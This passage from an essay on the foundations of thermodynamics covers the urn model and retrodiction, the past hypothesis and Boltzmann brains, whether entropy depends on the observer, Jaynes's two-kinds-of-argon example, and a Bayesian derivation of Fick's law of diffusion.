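For one step earlier we need to know how common each number was. If the process has been running for a very long time, each ball is equally likely to be in either urn, so n has probability π(n) = C(100, n)/2¹⁰⁰. This distribution is *stationary*, meaning that it stays the same from step to step. It also satisfies *detailed balance*, which means that moves from n to n + 1 are as frequent as moves back:

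π(n) × (100 − n)/100 = π(n + 1) × (n + 1)/100.

Both sides equal C(99, n)/2¹⁰⁰. Bayes's rule then gives the probability that the number was m one step ago:

P(m before | 70 now) = π(m) P(m → 70)/π(70) = P(70 → m),

where the last step uses detailed balance. So the number was 69 with probability 0.7 and 71 with probability 0.3, and the expected number one step earlier is also 69.6. A count of 71 is more likely than 69 to lead to 70 (0.71 against 0.31), but 69 occurs 5.3 times as often as 71, which more than makes up for it.

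The expected entropy one step away is 0.31 k higher than now in both directions. The expected number n steps away in either direction is 50 + 20 × 0.98ⁿ, or 57.3 after 50 steps. Once we know the present number, the past and the future are independent, so the chance that 70 lies between two 69s is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The second law would suggest the sequence 71, 70, 69, which has probability 0.21, as does its reverse.

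This retrodiction is correct for urns that have been running forever. Their count returns to 70 about once every 43,000 steps on average, almost always by rising by chance from around 50. Applying the retrodiction to urns that someone filled an hour ago would be a mistake.

### What a known start changes

If someone put all 100 balls in the left urn at a known time, the expected number one step before the present 70 is different:

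| When all 100 balls were on the left | Expected number one step ago |
|---|---|
| Unknown; the urns have been running forever | 69.6 |
| 30 steps ago | 71 |
| 46 steps ago | about 70.4 |
| 400 steps ago | 69.6 |

With 30 steps, every move must have taken a ball out of the left urn, so the count before the last step was certainly 71. With 46 steps, 70 is roughly the expected number after such a start, and the history looks like an ordinary rise in entropy. After 400 steps, the urns have had time to reach equilibrium and fluctuate away from it, so knowing the start no longer helps us infer the last step.

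In all four rows, the expected number one step later is 69.6. The urns form a *Markov process*, which means that once the present count is known, earlier counts don't improve a prediction. Uffink points out that this property is symmetric in time, although many physicists have called it the source of irreversible behaviour. In his view, the apparent asymmetry comes from using the forward probabilities and ignoring the backward ones, which depend on the earlier distribution. He also proposes calling a process reversible if its one-step backward and forward probabilities agree, and he counts the Ehrenfest model as reversible even away from equilibrium. The second row of the table shows that he is wrong about the model, because a count of 71 is certain one step back but has probability 0.3 one step ahead.

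### A low-entropy beginning

To get an arrow of time, we need an assumption about the initial state. In *Time and Chance* (2000), the philosopher David Albert proposes the *past hypothesis*, that the universe started in a macrostate of very low entropy. We then treat the microstates of that macrostate as equally likely and condition on what we observe now. This lets us infer that the ice came from a freezer rather than from lukewarm water. The freezer ran on fuel or sunlight, whose low entropy traces back to the early universe.

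The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020), finds the idea in lectures Boltzmann published in 1898. He adds that Boltzmann seems in the end to have preferred a *fluctuation hypothesis*, in which the order we see is a chance departure from equilibrium. The urn example shows the problem with this. If the process runs forever, 70 balls on the left occur 3 × 10²⁵ times as often as 100, so someone who sees 70 should conclude that the fluctuation peaked there, not that it reached 100 and is now on its way back. By the same reasoning, a fluctuation that produces only one brain with false memories, which physicists call a *Boltzmann brain*, is far more common than one that produces the whole history the brain seems to remember.

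The past hypothesis is a claim about the world, since whether the universe began with low entropy doesn't depend on what anyone knows. But Earman doubts that the claim is clear. In "The Past-Hypothesis: Not Even False" (2006), he argued that the Boltzmann entropy of the early universe is probably ill-defined, because general relativity offers no satisfactory way to measure volumes in the space of possible universes. He also argued that a low initial value would not explain why thermodynamics works so well for a flask of gas today. The second objection seems harder to answer. A universe can start with low entropy and still contain a flask whose molecules are all about to rush into one corner. To call that improbable, we need to treat the initial microstates as equally likely, and then show that this carries over to a flask someone fills billions of years later.

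In *Why do we remember the past and not the future* (2014), the physicist Carlo Rovelli conjectured that almost any motion of a rich enough system obeys the second law, in one direction of time or the other, for some choice of large-scale variables. If so, the early universe need not have been special. We might interact with the universe through variables whose entropy was low at one end of its history. But which variables our bodies and instruments respond to is a fact of physics, not a rule of reasoning.

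### Knowledge of the preparation

Jaynes didn't need cosmology, because his proof begins with a system that someone has prepared in complete equilibrium. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* distinguishes two meanings that the probability distribution can have here. It can express how strongly an observer believes the system is in each microstate, or how often a preparation procedure produces that microstate.

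On the first meaning, nothing favours the future over the past. On the second, the direction comes from the idea of preparation. An experimenter who confines a gas to the left half on Monday influences where it will be on Tuesday, but nobody has a procedure that can be carried out on Tuesday to confine the gas on Monday. Jaynes's argument about processes that work every time also relies on this, since an experimenter chooses the starting macrostate and observes the final one. *Dynamics of states of infinite quantum systems* (2026), which proves Clausius's law for such systems, holds that a direction of time has to be assumed, and that it enters the proof through the "preparation part" of an adiabatic process.

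A preparation is an event, so if the experimenter forgets it, her retrodiction changes but the gas's history doesn't. The premise of a known preparation works well for a laboratory, but not for a glacier or the Sun, which nobody prepared. Even in a laboratory, the preparation is in the past, so the person reading the gauge today knows of it only through her memory or a notebook.

### Records and memories

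Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, use footprints on a beach to examine whether we can trust the notebook without assuming the second law. Footprints are evidence that someone walked there only if the sand was smooth beforehand. Smooth sand, like blank paper, is a special state that the recording process uses up. Similarly, storing a memory orders the brain while raising the entropy of the surroundings, as *Entropy, biological evolution and the psychological arrow of time* (2014) points out.

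If we reason from the present macrostate alone, the same argument applies to the notebook as to the ice. Ink that spells "partition removed at noon" is then more likely to have come together by chance than from a pen at noon, because the pen requires a past with lower entropy. So we can't use the notebook to rule out the lukewarm water unless we assume the notebook is reliable. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that the second law is the only known ground for trusting records, while all our evidence for the second law comes from records.

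They show that this circle proves less than either side might like. Let a be "the records are reliable" and b be "the second law holds", and suppose each makes the other nearly certain. By Bayes's rule,

P(a)/P(b) = P(a | b)/P(b | a) ≈ 1.

The two probabilities are nearly equal, but they could both be 0.99 or both be 0.01. The circular argument therefore neither establishes the second law nor gives evidence against it. Wolpert and colleagues assume that the records supporting Newton's laws are reliable, and call this the minimum assumption needed to discuss the matter.

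### Conditioning on one moment or two

Wolpert and colleagues then treat the entropy of the universe as a stationary, time-symmetric Markov process, much like the count in the urns, an assumption they call the *entropy conjecture*. The process alone doesn't determine the moments at which we should fix the entropy to a known value, and familiar hypotheses differ only in that choice. If we fix the entropy only at the Big Bang, we get the past hypothesis, and expected entropy rises from then on. If we fix it only at the present, entropy was higher yesterday and we are probably Boltzmann brains. They add an intermediate case in which entropy was lowest in the year 1000. Records of every experiment from the past thousand years would then be reliable, and the second law would hold throughout that time, but before then entropy would have been fluctuating downward.

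Bayesian reasoning requires conditioning on everything we know. Since we know something about entropy both now and in the early universe, we should fix it at both moments. In *Boltzmann Bridges*, Scharnhorst, Wolpert and Rovelli (2024) worked out the consequences for a gas of 50 molecules in two chambers. Each molecule switches chambers with probability 0.01 at each step, and all start in the right chamber. After 100 steps, we expect 21.7 molecules in the left chamber.

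Suppose we find only 10. A molecule now on the left was already there at step 50 with probability 0.5, and one now on the right was on the left at step 50 with probability 0.178. The expected number on the left at step 50 is therefore

10 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.178 = 12.1,

which is more than 10. The expected entropy at step 50 is about 25 k, against 23 k now. So entropy rose from the low start, peaked, and has been falling up to the present, even though we assumed a low-entropy past. A low beginning therefore doesn't guarantee that entropy has been rising lately.

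For large systems this makes no practical difference. The chance of finding 10 or fewer molecules on the left is about 1 in 2,200, and with 5,000 molecules in the same proportions it is below one in 10²⁶⁰. Scharnhorst and colleagues acknowledge that with very many particles the second law holds with a probability extremely close to 1. The present reading also matters less if it is imprecise. In *Closed Quantum Boltzmann Bridges*, Kazemian, Farhani and Javanmard (2026) found that adding more noise to the later observation brought the curve closer to the one computed from the start alone.

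Klimenko (2025), in *Two Types of Temporal Symmetry in the Laws of Nature*, holds that the direction of time arises from the mathematics of processes with fixed initial and final states, without any postulate that favors a direction. But in the two-chamber gas, if the left chamber has the same number of molecules at the start and the end, the expected history is the same forwards and backwards. It has a direction only when those numbers differ, and the mathematics doesn't require them to.

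Wolpert and colleagues call the second law and the Boltzmann brain hypothesis "equally legitimate (or not)". The two have the same form, since each fixes entropy at a single moment, but that doesn't make them equally well supported. If our records are reliable, they include good evidence of a low-entropy early universe, and conditioning on that evidence rules out the Boltzmann brain. If our records are unreliable, we have no reason to believe the mechanics that the argument for Boltzmann brains relies on. Wolpert and colleagues make both points but explicitly decline to argue for or against any of the hypotheses. Their result also depends on treating the universe's entropy as stationary, the assumption that made 69.6 the right answer for the past of the urns. That assumption may not hold in an expanding universe, and they acknowledge that a treatment without cosmology may be incomplete.

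The second law's direction in time therefore doesn't come from inference. If we know only that entropy is low at one moment, we should expect it to be higher both before and after. To derive a law with a direction in time, we also have to assume that entropy was low at one end of the history. Whether it was low there is a question about the world. We can answer it only by trusting records, and we could distrust them without breaking the rules of probability.

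## Whether entropy depends on who is looking

Glaciers melted long before there was anyone to make inferences about them. Many critics think this is enough to refute Jaynes. Their argument is short:

1. Ice in a warm room melts whether or not anyone knows anything about it.
2. The second law explains why it melts.
3. So the second law is not about what anyone knows.

The conclusion also requires the premise that something which makes no difference to an event can't be part of its explanation. Few people would deny this, so a defender of Jaynes has to dispute that the second law explains the melting.

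### Ice, milk and distant stars

In *Time and Chance*, Albert asks how our ignorance of the exact state of some molecules could help make milk dissolve in coffee. He thinks any answer faces a dilemma. If probabilities have something to do with how things turn out, then we can't tell from a cup's macrostate alone which of its microstates are likelier. If they don't, they can't explain what the milk does.

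Albert also argues that ignorance doesn't determine the probabilities. Suppose all we know about a number is that it lies between 0 and 1. If we measure the interval from a to b by b − a, the chance that the number is above 1/2 is 1/2. If we measure it by b² − a², the chance is 3/4. Albert knows of no good argument that either measure is more natural. In his view, attempts to settle such questions by symmetry, including Jaynes's, have failed.

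Albert considers it an empirical discovery that volume in phase space gives the right probabilities for gases, and he thinks this rule has limits. A bathtub takes up more room than a kitchen drawer, for example, but the spatula in an apartment is nearly always in the drawer. He therefore applies the volume rule only to macrostates.

Popper also opposed what he called the subjectivist theory of entropy in his autobiography, *Unended Quest*. In *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, Sheldon Goldstein, Joel Lebowitz, Roderich Tumulka and Nino Zanghì ask whether heat flows from cold to hot in distant stars, or did so before humans existed. If it doesn't, they see no reason to bring observers into the explanation. One could answer that heat flows there just as it would if someone were watching, but they reply that the observer still plays no part in the explanation.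 They also consider the view, close to Jaynes's, that entropy measures the beliefs of a rational observer. On that view each macrostate has a correct distribution, so nobody's actual beliefs matter.

### Whether the reply concedes the point

The usual reply is that inference explains why we expect the ice to melt, and mechanics explains why it melts. Jaynes drew this distinction in 1989, writing that physical prediction tries to describe the world, whereas inference describes only what we know about it. Confusing the two leads people to mistake their own ignorance for a property of nature, an error he called the *mind projection fallacy*. On this view, the second law doesn't explain why ice melts, so the critics' second premise is false.

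Anyone who gives this reply concedes most of what the critics want. The critics can agree that someone who knows only the temperatures should expect the ice to melt. But they claim that "entropy rises" is a statement about ice and rooms, and under this reply that statement still has to be justified by mechanics.

It also leaves unexplained why the expectation comes true every time. Robertson and Franklin (2024) describe this puzzle in *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*. The probabilities seem to express ignorance, because someone who knew every position and momentum wouldn't need them, yet they work for everything from steam engines to stars. A rule of reasoning can't guarantee that, and neither can the equations of motion alone, because they also allow microstates in which the ice grows.

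Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, gave an explanation that does cover the melting. He wrote that nearly all possible changes of macrostate lead to higher entropy because the higher-entropy macrostates contain overwhelmingly more microstates. When a gram of ice melts in a warm room, total entropy rises by 0.08 joules per kelvin, so the final macrostate has about exp(6 × 10²¹) times the volume of the initial one. This is Boltzmann's explanation, which Goldstein and his co-authors defend. It doesn't mention anyone's knowledge, but it does make an assumption about the ice, that it is not in one of the rare microstates that behave differently.

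So the objection succeeds against the claim that ice melts because of what we don't know, but it doesn't settle whether the *amount* of entropy depends on the observer. The formula k ln W applies only to a specified macrostate, and someone has to choose the variables that define it.

### One crystal with several entropies

In 1965, Jaynes illustrated how entropy depends on the choice of variables with a crystal of Rochelle salt, which produces a voltage under pressure. One experimenter works with the crystal's temperature and pressure and finds an entropy that is a function of those two variables. Another works with its temperature, electric polarisation and strain (how much it is deformed) and finds an entropy that is a function of those three. Jaynes concluded that it is meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy without specifying the variables. The mathematician Harold Grad (1961) had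 made a similar point. He wrote that the proper choice of entropy depends on the investigator's interests and the precision available, and he blamed much of the confusion in the subject on the belief "that there is only one entropy".

The example shows less than Jaynes suggests. If nobody bends the crystal or applies a voltage, it settles at a definite strain and polarisation for each temperature and pressure. At those values the experimenters' two functions give the same entropy, apart from a difference far too small to measure.

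Two experimenters who describe the same crystal with different variables will disagree about whether it obeys the second law only if someone has changed a variable that one of them leaves out. Suppose a voltage keeps the crystal polarised, and an experimenter who tracks only temperature and pressure hasn't noticed it. The voltage lines up electric charges inside the crystal, so its entropy is lower than his formula gives. Someone then insulates the crystal and slowly turns the voltage down. The charges fall out of line and the crystal cools. This is the electrocaloric effect. By his formula, the entropy of the insulated crystal has fallen, which the second law forbids.

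### Two kinds of argon

Gibbs discussed a cleaner case in the 1870s. A partition divides a box into two equal halves, each holding N molecules of gas at the same temperature and pressure. Someone then removes the partition. If the two gases are different, each spreads into twice its original volume, and the total entropy rises by 2Nk ln 2. If they are the same gas, the entropy doesn't change.

The rise in entropy doesn't depend on how different the gases are. It is 2Nk ln 2 even if they differ in only one respect, but zero if they are identical. Physicists call this the *Gibbs paradox*, and many textbooks say that only quantum theory resolves it.

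Jaynes found a resolution in Gibbs's own early work. To undo the mixing of two different gases, we have to return every molecule to the half it came from, which requires work. To undo the mixing of a single gas, we only have to put the partition back, because the original macrostate didn't specify which molecules were in which half. So the entropy of mixing drops suddenly to zero because of what we mean by undoing the process, not because of any sudden change in the molecules.

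Jaynes then imagined that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which behave identically in every experiment anyone can do today. In the next century, chemists discover an element he called Whifnium, which lets A2 through but blocks A1. Later they find Whafnium, which does the reverse. He thought the discovery of isotopes had come close to making this story real.

The formula k ln W gives an entropy of mixing for each century. Each half of the box has volume V. For today's physicist, the macrostate before mixing is "N argon atoms in each half". There are C(2N, N) ways to choose which atoms are on the left, so the position part of the phase-space volume W is C(2N, N) × V²ᴺ. After mixing, each atom can be anywhere in the box, so the position part is (2V)²ᴺ, which is larger by a factor of about √(πN). For a mole of each kind, the entropy therefore rises by about 28 k, or 4 × 10⁻²² joules per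 kelvin, which is negligible.

For the later physicist, the macrostate before mixing is "all the A1 on the left and all the A2 on the right". Only one assignment of atoms to the two sides fits it, so its volume is V²ᴺ. The volume after mixing is again (2V)²ᴺ, and the entropy rises by k ln 2²ᴺ = 2Nk ln 2, or 11.5 joules per kelvin. The atoms may follow the same paths in both cases. The physicists disagree because they assign the same initial microstate to macrostates of very different volume.

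### The work available from mixing

The later physicist can turn this entropy into work. She replaces the partition with a Whifnium piston and a Whafnium piston, side by side in the middle of the box, and keeps the box in a heat bath at temperature T. A1 pushes the Whifnium piston, which blocks only A1, to the right, while A2 pushes the Whafnium piston, which blocks only A2, to the left. If the pistons move slowly, each gas doubles its volume at constant temperature and does work NkT ln 2, for a total of 2NkT ln 2. With a mole of each gas at 300 kelvin, this is 3,458 joules, all drawn from the bath as heat. With only the Whifnium piston, A2 spreads through the box without doing any work, and she gets half as much.

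Suppose Jaynes's Mr A has never heard of the two kinds of argon, and Mr B moves the pistons. To A, the argon starts and ends in the same state. He sees 3,458 joules of heat leave the bath and turn entirely into work, so he calculates that total entropy has fallen by 11.5 joules per kelvin. He can't attribute this to chance, because on his account the probability of such a fall is at most exp(−8 × 10²³). B sees no violation of the second law, since the argon's entropy has risen by exactly as much as the bath's has fallen. He can push the pistons back, which takes the same amount of work and returns the heat to the bath.

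This is why Jaynes limited the law to what people can do with the variables they have chosen. B could see an apparent violation just as A could, because A2 may itself consist of two kinds that a third person can separate. Jaynes advised an experimenter who sees one to look for the missing variable before announcing a discovery.

The law can still be refuted, even though one can always suggest that there is a hidden variable, because that suggestion has consequences A can test. If he puts the used argon back between B's pistons, he will get no work from it, because the gas has already mixed. He will get work only from fresh bottles that B has filled. A hidden variable can supply only a limited amount of work before someone has to do work to reset it. A machine that kept producing work from the same gas and the same bath, and returned to its starting state each time, would be a real violation,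 because by Liouville's theorem no choice of variables could account for it.

### Knowledge and equipment

Jaynes treated B's greater knowledge and his greater control as two sides of the same thing. He compared the work with a catch of fish, which is an objective number even though it depends on how much the angler knows about fish. But an angler's knowledge affects the catch only by changing what the angler does. The argon allows us to separate knowledge from equipment:

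| Does the operator know about the two kinds? | Pistons in the box | Work at 300 kelvin, one mole of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 0 |
| Yes | None | 0 |
| Yes | Whifnium only | 1,729 joules |
| No | Both | 3,458 joules |
| Yes | Both | 3,458 joules |

A machine with both pistons can extract all the available work even if nobody knows why it works, while a theorist who is sure that there are two kinds of gas but has no pistons can extract none. The machine works whichever side each kind starts on, since the gas that each piston blocks pushes it in the right direction, and a simple hoist can lift a weight whichever way a piston moves. The final positions of the pistons record which kind was on which side, but that is one bit, compared with 1.2 × 10²⁴ bits of entropy of mixing.

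In this case, the work depends on the equipment, and knowledge matters because people need it to build and use pistons. Jaynes came close to saying this in 1965, when he offered two readings of the volume W. In the "subjective" reading, W measures our ignorance of the microstate, and in the "objective" reading, it measures the experimenter's control over the microstate. The argon example supports the objective reading. Szilard's engine doesn't restore the subjective one, because its information has to be stored in a physical memory that controls the partition.

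### What fixes the macrostate

Goldstein and his co-authors hold that an individual system has the Boltzmann entropy of whichever macrostate it is in, regardless of what anyone believes. Albert finds it obvious that thermodynamic entropy is an attribute of individual systems, and Shalizi also holds this view.

The best argument that entropy doesn't depend on who is looking is the case of a sealed room containing a battery-powered heater that may be on or off. Suppose that the heater, if on, raises the room's entropy by 10 joules per kelvin in ten minutes. Someone who thinks on and off are equally likely will have a probability distribution spread over both outcomes, and its Gibbs entropy will have risen by 5 joules per kelvin, plus a negligible k ln 2. But the room's thermodynamic entropy has risen either by 10 or not at all, so 5 is wrong in both cases. A follower of Jaynes can answer that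 his version of the law covers only processes that turn out the same way every time, and that a glance at a thermometer would correct the distribution. This reply protects the law, but 5 is still not the rise in the room's entropy.

The weak point is the division into macrostates. Goldstein and his co-authors admit that it is partly a human choice, but they say the choice matters less as the number of particles grows. This is true of the precision of the measurements, since measuring four variables each ten times more finely changes the entropy by at most about 9 k, however large the system. But the choice of variables still matters in large systems. The difference between A's and B's entropies for the unmixed argon is 2Nk ln 2, which grows in proportion to the number of atoms. Goldstein and his co-authors also say that Boltzmann's entropy gives an objective answer to a question that interests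 humans. That seems right, but the question has to include the list of variables. Then their view is much closer to Jaynes's than their criticism of him suggests, since he wrote that two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong.

Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, define entropy relative to *resources*, the operations that an agent, human or not, can perform on a system. Entropy limits the work those operations can extract. They compare this with special relativity, in which the time between two events depends on the reference frame, but everyone agrees on its value in any given frame. Likewise, A and B can agree that the entropy of mixing is zero relative to A's equipment and 2Nk ln 2 relative to B's. Robertson and Prunkl conclude that thermodynamics is less fundamental than mechanics but no less objective.

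Robertson and Prunkl also answer Maxwell, who thought that the law holds only for creatures unable to handle single molecules. People can now handle single molecules, and nobody has built an engine that exceeds the maximum efficiency the law allows. The general reason would be Landauer's principle that erasing a memory releases a minimum amount of heat, though they acknowledge a fierce dispute over whether anyone has proved it in full generality.

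The comparison with reference frames is the weakest part of their case. In relativity, either observer can work out the other's measurements, and neither frame is better. The physicists Philippe Faist and Renato Renner have shown how to get from one observer's description of a system to another's, but in the argon example this takes us only from B's description to A's. A can't work out B's entropy because he doesn't know how much of each kind of argon is in each bottle. B can do everything A can do and more, so resources are ranked in a way that reference frames aren't, and someone could still ask whether there is a most complete list of operations. If there were, it would include control over every atom, which would leave almost no entropy.

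### What the probabilities describe

Robertson and Prunkl also rely on quantum mechanics. They define work and heat through average energies that come from a system's quantum state, and they note that most people regard quantum probabilities as the most objective in nature. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, argue that appeals to objective quantum probabilities misdiagnose the problem. They think thermodynamics looks subjective because its concepts are relational, and better probabilities wouldn't change that. They want to replace the choice between "objective" and "subjective" with a finer classification that includes the epistemic (a matter of what someone knows), the relational and the means-relative (a matter of what someone can do). The argon example supports them on quantum probabilities, because the work would still depend on the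 pistons even if quantum mechanics supplied every probability in the box.

They illustrate their view with *passivity*. A state is passive if nobody can get work out of it, on average, by changing the external forces on the system and then returning them to their initial values. Suppose a system has energy levels 0, ε and 3ε, with probabilities 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24. This state is passive because the probabilities fall as the energy rises, but two copies together are not. The chance that both are in the middle level, with total energy 2ε, is 0.068, while the chance that the first is at the bottom and the second at the top, with total energy 3ε, is 0.12. Swapping these two joint states yields 0.052ε of work on average. Pusz and Woronowicz proved in 1978 that, apart from states of lowest energy, only the canonical distribution stays passive however many copies one combines.

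This argument gives a reason for using the canonical distribution that doesn't refer to missing information. Its weakest point is that it assumes the levels have probabilities. It shows which probabilities leave no work to extract, but doesn't explain what a probability is. It also allows any change of external forces, including many that no laboratory could produce, so applying it to a real gas means returning to the list of feasible operations.

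Wallace (2024), in *What Gibbsian Statistical Mechanics Says*, denies that the probabilities have to be beliefs. On his reading, a Gibbs distribution gives the probabilities of a system's microstates. Thermodynamics is statistical too, so its energy is an average and its entropy is a function of the distribution. Definite statements about a mole of gas follow from the law of large numbers. He argues that physicists already work this way. In one kind of experiment, they let strands of DNA settle in a warm liquid, stretch them one at a time, and compare the spread of results with the predicted probabilities. Stretching a single strand can take less work than the second law seems to require, but the average over many strands can't be less.

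These probabilities needn't be frequencies over time in one system either. Wallace describes a magnet that cools from a high temperature and becomes magnetised in a random direction. Someone who measures it repeatedly will find the same direction almost every time, although the distribution gives all directions equal probability. Testing the distribution requires heating and cooling many magnets. If someone instead magnetised them all in the same direction and they have stayed that way, the distribution is wrong for them, whatever anyone believes.

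Wallace leaves open what makes a distribution the right one for a system. It could be the system's quantum state, a frequency among similarly prepared systems, or a degree of belief that the physics makes objective. In the argon example, if the right distribution is a frequency among similar preparations, B's bottles contain A1 and A2 in known halves, and A's distribution for them is mistaken. B's may be mistaken too, if a third person can divide A2 further. The right distribution could then contain detail that nobody uses, and by Liouville's theorem its entropy would never rise. To recover the second law, Wallace needs the large-scale variables to settle to the values the canonical distribution gives. He admits this is notoriously hard to prove, though he thinks physicists have made substantial progress on quantum systems in the past thirty years.

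### Information loss as a law of nature

In *Information Loss as a Foundational Principle for the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Duncan and Semura keep the link between entropy and information but take the observer out of it. They propose that nature itself loses information, under a law separate from mechanics: "No process can result in a net gain of information." If they are right, the state of a gas may really be no more definite than the constraints on it. The maximum entropy rule would then work because it describes what the gas does.

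Duncan and Semura start from attempts to derive the second law from mechanics. They say that every successful derivation discards information at some step, for example by coarse-graining or by assuming that colliding molecules have unrelated velocities. Since physicists have to discard information to match what they observe, Duncan and Semura suggest that nature discards it too.

The weakest step is the inference that a detail has been lost because a calculation succeeds without it. The detail may still exist but make no difference to the quantities that someone measures. A person can predict the pressure of a gas without knowing which half of the box each molecule came from. Duncan and Semura themselves point out that mechanics doesn't lose information, by Liouville's theorem, so their law would be new physics and would need its own evidence.

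Hahn's spin echo counts against the simplest version of the idea that nature loses information, because the second pulse restores order that a derivation would treat as lost if it averaged over the directions of the spins between the pulses. Nature might lose information slowly enough to leave the echo intact. But Duncan and Semura don't give a rate, and without one it is hard to say what experiment could show whether information is really lost or nobody has the equipment to recover it.

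## Diffusion worked out by Bayes's rule

Clausius's law rules out perfume returning to its bottle, but it doesn't tell us how fast the scent crosses the room. In the 1989 paper where he discussed muscles, Jaynes also calculated a flow in progress. He chose the example because its reasoning is clear and its arithmetic trivial, and he presented it as a puzzle that disappears once physicists treat probabilities as information.

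### A bead in water

Put a plastic bead 0.9 micrometres across in water at room temperature. Water molecules strike it from all sides, and at any instant the blows don't quite cancel, so the bead jitters. In 1908 the French physicist Paul Langevin wrote down an equation of motion for such a particle:

m dv/dt = −γv + f + ξ(t).

The left side is the bead's mass times its acceleration. The term −γv is the drag of the water, which is proportional to the bead's velocity v, and f is any steady outside force, such as the bead's weight. The last term, ξ(t), is a random force that averages zero and whose value at one moment can't be used to predict its value at the next. The same water molecules cause both the drag and the random force.

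According to *Brownian Motion*, an editorial essay in Einstein's collected papers, Marian Smoluchowski's formula for how far a particle wanders differed from Einstein's only by a numerical factor. Langevin answered that Smoluchowski's method, correctly applied, gives Einstein's result.

Drag wipes out the effect of any push in a time of about m/γ, which for this bead is 40 billionths of a second. Over longer times we can neglect the left side of the equation and treat the motion as a string of small steps. In a short time dt the bead moves by

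dx = (f/γ) dt + √(2D dt) g,

where g is a fresh random number each time, taken from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Physicists call this a Langevin equation too. The first term is the *drift*, the steady motion that the outside force causes. The second spreads the bead's possible positions, and the *diffusion coefficient* D sets how fast. For this bead, D is 0.5 square micrometres per second.

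The Fokker-Planck equation describes the probability p(x, t) of finding the bead near position x at time t. It follows from the steps, most simply when there is no outside force. A bead that arrives at x by a step Δ started at x − Δ, so

p(x, t + dt) = average over Δ of p(x − Δ, t) ≈ p − ⟨Δ⟩ ∂p/∂x + ½⟨Δ²⟩ ∂²p/∂x²,

where the angle brackets mean averages. The average step is zero and the average squared step is 2D dt. Subtracting p and dividing by dt gives

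∂p/∂t = D ∂²p/∂x².

The second derivative is negative at a peak and positive in a hollow, so peaks sink and hollows fill. If there is also a drift b = f/γ, the equation becomes

∂p/∂t = −∂(bp)/∂x + D ∂²p/∂x².

*DDIM Redux* (2024) treats diffusion as a conservation law. Probability at a point changes only when a current carries it in or out. The current is bp − D ∂p/∂x, where bp comes from the drift and −D ∂p/∂x from the spreading.

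For a bead that starts at a known point and feels no force, the solution is a bell curve with variance 2Dt. The bead typically wanders 1 micrometre in a second but only 10 micrometres in 100 seconds. Einstein explained in *Theory of Brownian Motion* (1908) that this happens because displacements in successive intervals cancel as often as they add up.

### Where a sugar molecule came from

Jaynes considered a solution of sugar in water, so dilute that the sugar molecules almost never meet. If the solution is sweeter at one end, sugar flows towards the other until the sweetness is even. *Fick's law* describes the flow:

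J = −D dn/dx.

Here n is the density of sugar molecules and J is the number that cross a unit area each second.

To derive the law, we need the average velocity of the molecules at a given place. Their thermal speed, around 100 metres per second, is no help because its direction keeps changing. Jaynes therefore took the average velocity over an interval from a time τ before the present to a time τ after it:

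v = [x(t + τ) − x(t − τ)]/2τ.

The water is as likely to knock a molecule left as right, so its expected future position is its present one. The laws of mechanics work equally well in both directions of time, which suggests that its expected past position is also its present one. If so, v is zero and no sugar flows. This seems unavoidable, because a molecule surrounded by water is not affected by there being more sugar on one side.

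Jaynes found the mistake in the estimate of the past. A molecule now at x could have come from many earlier positions z, and there were more molecules at some of them than at others. By Bayes's rule, the probability of each z is proportional to the density there, n(z), times the probability of moving from z to x. The second factor is a bell curve whose variance σ² is the mean square displacement in time τ:

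P(z | x) ∝ n(z) exp[−(z − x)²/2σ²].

The most probable z is where the derivative of the logarithm vanishes:

d ln n/dz − (z − x)/σ² = 0, so z = x + σ² d ln n/dx.

The most probable earlier position lies towards the denser side. The forward estimate needs no such correction, because once we know where a molecule is, its earlier whereabouts don't help us predict its next move. The average velocity and the flow are therefore

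v = −(σ²/2τ) d ln n/dx and J = nv = −(σ²/2τ) dn/dx.

This is Fick's law, with Einstein's formula D = σ²/2τ.

For the beads, D is 0.5 square micrometres per second, so in one second σ² is 1 square micrometre. If the density rises to the right by about 10 percent per micrometre, d ln n/dx is 0.1 per micrometre. A bead's most probable position one second ago is then 0.1 micrometres to the right of where it is now, and the drift velocity is −0.1/2, or −0.05 micrometres per second.

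Counting beads in a crude model gives the same result. Suppose three neighbouring cells, 1 micrometre apart, hold 90, 100 and 110 beads, and each bead hops one cell left or right every second with equal probability. On average, the middle cell receives 45 beads from the left and 55 from the right. Their average position one second earlier was therefore 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 micrometres to the right of the middle cell, although about half of them will hop each way in the next second.

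Jitter gives one bead's average velocity over the two seconds a typical spread of 0.71 micrometres per second, fourteen times the drift. Jaynes conceded that his estimate is a poor guide to the motion of any one particle. But the relative error of the total flow falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of particles, and he put that number at about 10¹⁶ for a weak sugar solution.

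Jaynes also thought his method did more than recover Fick's law. Fick had assumed that the flow depends on the density gradient, whereas Jaynes derived this. His calculation also showed that D is constant only if σ² grows in proportion to τ. This condition fails for the bead over times shorter than 40 billionths of a second, when the bead is still coasting and σ² grows as τ². Jaynes wrote that in such cases the flow would depend on an average of the gradient over the recent past.

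### The exact backward drift

There is a loose step in the derivation. Price (2024), in *Fickian Insights Using Probability Theory as Logic*, notes that the gradient in the formula for z belongs to the earlier time and place, and that Jaynes seems to have assumed it was close enough to the gradient at x now. One can remove the assumption by asking for the average earlier position instead of the most probable one. Let n₀(z) be the density a time τ ago and G(x − z) the bell curve for the displacement. The present density collects molecules from every earlier position:

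n(x) = ∫ n₀(z) G(x − z) dz.

The derivative of G with respect to x is G × (z − x)/σ², so

dn/dx = ∫ n₀(z) G(x − z) (z − x)/σ² dz = n(x) (⟨z⟩ − x)/σ²,

where ⟨z⟩ is the average earlier position of the molecules now at x. Therefore

⟨z⟩ = x + σ² d ln n/dx.

This formula is exact for any initial density and any τ, and it uses the present density. Statisticians call it Tweedie's formula.

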